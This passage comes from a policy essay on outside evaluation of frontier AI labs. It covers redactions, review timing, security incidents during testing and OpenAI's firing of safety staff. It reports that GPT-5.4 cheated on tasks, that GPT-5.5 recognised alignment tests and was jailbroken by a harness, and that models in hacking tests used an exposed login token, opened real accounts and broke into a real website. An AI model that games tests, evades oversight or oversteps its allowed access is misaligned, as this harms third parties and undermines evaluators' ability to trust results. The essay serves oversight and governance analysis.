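But the rule gives the company considerable influence over facts that were never written down. If an engineer told Apollo that colleagues had discussed a warning sign and decided not to record it, Apollo would have no document to find. It would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story, and asking might reveal the source. The engineer could foresee this and keep quiet, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute over sensitive information.

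Whether Apollo can establish a claim independently also depends on the records it can see, and OpenAI selects many of those. A refusal to attest would still be informative. If Apollo reported that OpenAI had declined to confirm six statements about how staff handled warnings, readers would be right to worry. But they could not tell whether the statements were false, unproven or merely awkward, and OpenAI could say it had refused for legal reasons.

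One possible improvement would be to let employees give evidence in confidence to someone other than the evaluator. A lawyer trusted by both sides could hear the engineer, question two colleagues separately and tell Apollo only whether the accounts agreed. This would give the engineer some protection from OpenAI, while also protecting the company somewhat from rumours.

### Taking the decision away from the company

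In all these arrangements, the company that an evaluator criticises has the first say over what readers may see, and often the final say. Developers and their critics disagree about how much harm this does, and evidence could settle part of that disagreement. A neutral expert could read a sample of past redactions from several companies and sort them by what they concealed. If most resembled the five that METR examined in March, the public would be losing little. If the redactions were concentrated on findings that made the company look bad, the stated reasons for them would deserve much less trust.

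The same kind of expert could rule on redactions before publication. The evaluator would submit the full draft, the company would mark its proposed redactions and explain them, and the expert would compare the harm from publishing each passage with what readers would lose without it. METR made roughly this comparison in March, but it had no power to restore a passage. Judges do something similar when they read a disputed document in private before deciding whether the other side may see it. The expert could also suggest a compromise, such as giving a range instead of an exact figure.

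Independent experts to rule on companies' redactions would be hard to find. They would need to understand AI training well enough to tell a real trade secret from an embarrassing detail, have no stake in any developer, and keep extremely valuable information safe. Companies might also refuse to let an outsider overrule them on their most important secrets. They would more easily accept an expert who could only publish an opinion, for instance that seven of nine redactions were reasonable, and this would still discourage the worst abuses.

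Another solution, which METR suggested in a June 2025 post, is to give different readers different versions. According to *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, PulseAugur's summary of the post, companies could share sensitive information with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries when they can't share it with everyone. METR also acknowledged that disclosure could leak competitive information or give developers a reason to avoid discovering risks.

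Under such a rule, evaluators would send their full report to a regulator on the day they published the redacted one. A company could then keep its training methods from competitors while the regulator still saw any dangerous finding it might have to act on. Evaluators would also have less reason to dispute every deletion. The European Commission can already demand documents from developers, but the United States has no equivalent regulator for frontier AI. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to see METR's full report. A subpoena could obtain one report about one company, but regular filing would require a law and an office with staff able to understand the reports.

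The public would still have to trust the regulator, and a government that wanted its country's companies to stay ahead might be content to leave an alarming report unpublished. Giving redactions an expiry date would help. A company could hide a weakness in its monitoring until it had fixed it, and its training figures for perhaps a year, unless the neutral expert agreed to an extension. By then the figures would be much less useful to a rival. They would come too late to affect the release of that model, but other researchers could check whether the evaluators had interpreted them correctly.

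## Can the collaboration last from one model to the next?

If a redaction expired after a year, other researchers could check the evidence, but the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major releases come roughly 110 days apart, so outside reviewers need a working relationship with the company that lasts from one launch to the next. Short deadlines, changes to the models and security worries strain that relationship. It also depends on a few employees who may leave or lose their jobs.

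### Testing time and release dates

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week to evaluate its o3 model before the planned launch. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that OpenAI had allowed six months for that model, and that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. A one-week test would presumably have missed them.

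The outside reviews of 2026 have needed much more than a week:

| Review | Time taken or planned | Share of a 110-day gap between releases |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI | 28 days from agreement to publication | 25% |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | 6 weeks | 38% |
| METR's review of Anthropic's February report on automated research | 52 days | 47% |
| METR's assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic | 85 days from start to publication | 77% |
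| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | 4 months | About 110% |

Most of these reviews were not tests for an imminent launch, so their length did less harm than it would have just before a release. But OpenAI has been moving quickly between models. At the end of May 2026 it was discussing outside tests of GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute was testing GPT-5.6 Sol by July 25, OpenAI was assessing a model called Astra by early August, and in September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A team that arrived in late May for four months would have seen the company shift its attention from one of these models to the next.

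Competition can shorten a review further. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised safety framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause is understandable, since one company's restraint may achieve little once a more dangerous model is on sale. But a rival's launch could change the standard while an evaluator is halfway through a two-month review.

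Findings can also reach the public late. OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors give the company time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin. The delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but if the repair takes two months, the report may describe a model that many customers have stopped using.

The problem is worst for harms that build up slowly. It might take a school year to find out whether the hypothetical chatbot for teenagers makes its users lonelier, and the company would probably replace the underlying model two or three times in that period. Evaluators could follow the same teenagers through each replacement, but they would struggle to tell which model had caused any change.

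Evaluators who work inside the company can start months before a launch, as Apollo wants, but the developer will then keep training the checkpoint they tested.

### When a finding stops being true

A test result depends on the setup around the model as well as the model itself. OpenAI's guidance *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 29, 2026) calls this setup the "harness". It includes the prompts, tools and memory that a model works with, and the rules for retrying a failed step. A model may be able to finish a long task only with a harness that saves its progress.

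Under the guidance, evaluators should state what kind of claim they are testing. To find out what a model can do, they should use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably build. To compare two models, they should give both the same tasks, scoring and budget. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could carry out. For example, experts at the UK AI Security Institute used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to build a harness that repeated one successful trick throughout a conversation. The harness got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden material across the set of malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied.

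A finding can therefore become outdated even if nobody retrains the model. In another of the institute's tests, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million tokens would have underestimated what a patient attacker could do. As computing gets cheaper, more attackers will be able to afford the larger budget.

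Scores can be too high as well. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. METR's staff found that the model had cheated on some tasks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when they stopped counting those successes.

Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if good scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning contained moderate or strong signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. Further training might make a later version recognise such tests more often or respond to them differently, so it isn't safe to assume that Apollo's reassuring result would still hold.

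In its guidance for evaluators, OpenAI says it is sharing advice on how to get the best performance out of its models, and that METR and Apollo have had access to reasoning records since GPT-5. It also asks evaluators to include a baseline test with Codex, so that they don't rely on a stripped-down interface few people use. But the guidance expressly leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, the main subject of the pilots OpenAI announced six months later.

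A company could agree with its evaluators on what should trigger a new review. The list might look like this:

| Change | Why an old finding may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | It can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change | A short version of every important test, with a full review if results move |
| New tools, memory or internet access | The model can do things it couldn't do before | Tasks that use the new features |
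| A looser safeguard or a new group of users | The old tests assumed different protection or different people | Safeguards, with realistic users |
| Wider permissions inside the company | A misbehaving model could do more damage | Monitoring and access controls |
| A better attack or a much larger budget | Earlier tests may have understated the danger | Capabilities and safeguards, even if the model hasn't changed |
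| A serious incident or unexplained warning | The company's account of the risk may be wrong | The part of the safety argument that failed |

These triggers would work best with numbers fixed in advance. Suppose the chatbot missed 12 mentions of self-harm in 1,000 test conversations, and an updated version missed 18. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would still produce a gap that large roughly a quarter of the time. If the evaluators used 10,000 conversations for each version and counted 120 and 180 failures, chance would very rarely produce such a gap. A company that runs too few tests could honestly report no clear change after every update while the chatbot slowly got worse. Evaluators should therefore compare each version's result with the original result as well as the previous version's.

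It also matters who decides that a trigger applies. Under the EU code, the developer first judges whether a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an old one. That judgement would be harder to skew if evaluators wrote a set of automated tests and the developer ran them on every version. The evaluators would have to keep some tests secret, or the developer might train the model to pass them.

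A model's risk level can change within days. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests. Any outside finding from July that treated Astra as less dangerous would have needed immediate review. The announcement also gave OpenAI a stronger reason to be careful about who could use the model and on what terms.

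### Outside tests as a security risk

In July 2026, two outside tests of OpenAI's models went wrong. OpenAI (2026) described them on August 4 and stressed that they were separate from the Hugging Face breach.

The UK AI Security Institute asked models to break into a simulated network. It gave them live internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, and switched off the safeguards against hacking. In the prompt, it told the models which systems were out of bounds, but not how they could use the internet. The institute found 19 cases in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the two, the model used a login token that another developer's agent had left exposed online, and opened accounts with real internet services. In the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. That setup failed, and OpenAI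 reported no evidence that any real system had contacted the server. The institute detected the activity on July 28, three days after the tests began, and contained it within about an hour.

Irregular, a security company, ran the other test. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The invented name of a target happened to match a real website, and a model broke into that site, apparently believing it was part of the exercise.

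After these incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it works with outside testers. The review would cover how to identify risky tests, when to allow internet access or weaker safeguards, how to isolate a model and handle passwords, and when to stop. OpenAI said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation, and it did not announce a cut in access. The UK institute had already stopped the related tests and isolated the machines, and Irregular had paused its evaluations and begun writing a paper on safer methods.

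Tighter rules seem justified, since evaluators who study dangerous behaviour shouldn't put strangers' websites at risk. But the conditions that caused the trouble also made the institute's test informative. Testers can't see what a model would do with internet access if it has none, and a model with its safeguards on may refuse the task. Testers could restore some of the realism by copying parts of the internet into a closed network, though this would take time they often don't have.

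OpenAI said in November that its embedded programme relies on a secure environment at its own offices. Transluce, for instance, will use OpenAI's devices and workspace. This leaves fewer places from which an unreleased model could escape or a rival could steal it. It also makes the evaluators more dependent on the company, because they can't easily continue their work if they lose access to its offices. The Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's own testing systems, so moving a test into the developer's offices doesn't make it safe by itself.

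Security is a much weaker reason to restrict some other reviews. An evaluator can check whether the chatbot understands a regional dialect without having the model's weights or giving the model internet access. If a company applied the same strict rules to that test as to a cyberattack exercise, it would slow down the fairness review without protecting much.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees who had unusually close ties to outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, had also worked on OpenAI's side of that investigation. Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI, where she co-led the programme for writing safety cases.

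The Wall Street Journal broke the news on October 1. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, and each posted a separate account. Korbak and colleagues deny in the letter that they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their individual accounts differ:

| Employee | The issue, by the employee's account | The employee's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, only orally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation |
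| Wang | OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting, later asked IT to remove the access, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes |
| Balesni | He had worked with other companies on keeping AI reasoning easy to monitor | He removed sensitive details from documents, kept his managers informed, and understood that senior people supported the work |

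*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) is the source for Korbak's and Wang's statements about the reasons OpenAI gave them. Korbak also said a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter also denies that the three were the source of an article in The Information about model designs that would be harder to monitor. They argue that the article damaged their own work.

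OpenAI gives a quite different account. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as writing on October 9 that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, and did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face breach. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI described a significant breach of trust going beyond what the three had disclosed. The company denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. It said it was deeply sad about the outcome and praised the researchers' contributions and their willingness to challenge ideas.

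By October 9, OpenAI had not said publicly what information the three had mishandled, who received it, or which rules they broke. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Attackers could use such details, which would help explain a severe response. The letter mentions a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which the researchers say OpenAI never raised with them.

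Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI may have had strict written rules that its safety staff routinely interpreted loosely, with their managers' knowledge. The three could then have broken a clear policy while doing what everyone around them considered normal. Korbak's claim that policies were changing during the investigation fits this explanation, though general rules on confidential information would still have applied. Wang's case seems to depend on computer records that an outsider could check fairly easily. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for saying so little, but it could let someone neutral examine the policies and messages and publish a short conclusion.

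Earlier, in 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said that he had shown a planning document to three outside researchers for feedback after removing sensitive details, and that this was normal at the company. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, also relays Aschenbrenner's claim that he had received a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said that the security concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal. His account is strikingly similar to Balesni's, which doesn't show who was right in either case but does suggest that OpenAI had at least two years to clarify its rules on sharing documents.

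#### What it meant for auditors

The letter expressed the fear that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR, or to give auditors much less access. The company answered that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and on November 16 it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, so it did not end its work with METR. Auditors did get much less access than Altman had promised, but nobody has shown that the firings caused this. OpenAI had published a narrower plan for outside assessors in September, before the firings.

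The effect on conversations is harder to see. An employee who reads that a colleague lost his job over the way he talked to METR may decide to answer only the question asked, and METR would then hear less without knowing it. BNN Bloomberg quotes the letter's warning that such abrupt firings "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized". But if OpenAI is right that the three seriously misused information, ignoring the misuse could also have harmed the collaboration by making executives trust evaluators and their contacts less.

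The law probably offers the three little protection. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wrote on X that California law protects disclosures to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company, but not to private groups or the press. Nolan quotes him as adding that sharing with private groups probably shouldn't be protected, though he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. Representative Greg Casar said the firings looked like retaliation against whistleblowers.

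### Earlier departures

Before OpenAI lost the people who dealt with outside researchers, Google had lost some of its own. Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, which she had written with colleagues and with academics at the University of Washington. Google wanted the paper withdrawn or its employees' names removed. Gebru said Google had fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led its AI ethics team with Gebru. It accused Mitchell of moving confidential files out of the company, after she had reportedly searched her messages for evidence of how it had treated Gebru. Both women had helped write the 2020 plan for in-house audits.

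These departures visibly damaged Google's outside relationships. In March 2021 the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing suspended Google's sponsorship. Luke Stark, a professor in Canada, turned down a $60,000 research award from the company. The disputed paper still came out at the same conference.

Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles. The team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven, and had recently been studying the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into Microsoft's products. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules. There is little public evidence of how the layoffs affected outside researchers.

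OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, when Jan Leike, one of its leaders, left. The team was meant to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and OpenAI had started a $10 million grant programme for outside researchers in the same field. It is not publicly known how the closure affected relationships with those researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague, told Fortune (2024) that by August only about 16 of roughly 30 employees working on the safety of very advanced AI remained. He thought people were "individually giving up" rather than leaving in a coordinated way.

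OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee within weeks of the closure (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). Altman was one of its first leaders but stepped down from it that September. Transluce can now appeal to the committee, and the dismissed researchers wrote to it. The company's safety leaders have continued to change, and Gizmodo has joked about the turnover.

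Some departures have strengthened outside review. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for very advanced AI, left in October 2024 and now runs AVERI, where he can use what he learned inside the company to design audits of the whole industry. But an outside evaluator working with OpenAI that month would still have lost a useful contact.

### Making the work outlast a launch

Korbak and his colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Good rules would list what staff may share freely, what needs approval and from whom, and what they may never share. During an emergency, someone with authority would have to answer requests the same day. Such rules might well have prevented the dispute over Korbak's contact with METR, and would have made it easier to judge afterwards, but they would not have addressed Wang's access to an executive's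 email.

Clear rules can also be too narrow. Staff know what is allowed under Apollo's restrictions on talking to employees, but the restrictions will probably prevent some useful conversations. The rules should protect an employee who makes an honest mistake and reports it quickly, or people will avoid evaluators altogether.

An evaluator with only one contact has to start again if that person leaves. A second contact on the same team may not help much, since Korbak and Balesni both worked on the Hugging Face investigation and lost their jobs together. One contact on the safety team and another in internal audit would be safer. The audit contact would record what the evaluators asked for, what they received and what the company promised to fix. More people would then know sensitive details, but a good record would save a newcomer weeks of work.

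Transluce's first pilot lasts only six weeks, so OpenAI can see the results before deciding how much access to offer next time. A contract for two or three years would reduce the pressure this puts on the evaluator, particularly if the company could end it early only for stated reasons and had to explain its decision to the board. But a longer contract would also make the evaluator more likely to grow too close to the company, and it could lock in a poor evaluator. An evaluator with enough staff could limit that closeness by rotating the people who work with the company.

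Even a long contract can't guarantee that the evaluator stays independent. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, its researchers would have become insiders. A contract could require that, if a developer buys the evaluator, the evaluator hand over its work to another organisation.

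OpenAI already has a written anti-retaliation policy that recognises employees' right to report to government agencies. OpenAI says employees have also been able to raise concerns anonymously at any hour, by phone or online, since April 2024. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, called the policy the most comprehensive public commitment by a frontier developer, at a time when xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none. AIWI had also sent OpenAI an assessment of the 2024 policy.

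These channels help employees who want to report a danger, but they help much less when the company accuses someone of mishandling information during ordinary work with an evaluator. A law could protect employees who tell a contracted evaluator about a serious danger, as long as the evaluator has agreed to keep the information confidential. This would partly answer Bullock's objection, because the law wouldn't cover leaks to the press or to just any group that calls itself a safety organisation. The law would still have to define a serious danger, and an employee who misjudged whether a danger met that definition could lose their job.

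Evaluators also need their own channel for raising disagreements. Transluce must first take disagreements to its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate them to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and can approach the committee directly if that is not enough. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted report. If the committee keeps these reports, it can compare one model with the next even after OpenAI has replaced its evaluators and most of its safety staff.

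A company could have outsiders examine its monitoring, staffing and decision-making at fixed intervals, whether or not a launch was near. The interval could be about six months, the time between Anthropic's risk reports of February and August 2026. Evaluators could then plan their work, and the company couldn't time reviews to make itself look good. Each review could begin with the previous one's unresolved findings. In March, for example, evaluators might check whether the company had fixed the gaps they found in September in the chatbot's understanding of slang.

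With 110 days between releases, however, a company would usually launch one or two models between such reviews. It could also schedule a risky launch for the week after the evaluators left. Short tests of every version, and a full review whenever a trigger applied, would cover most of that gap. The company would have to pay evaluators to stay available even when they had nothing to test.
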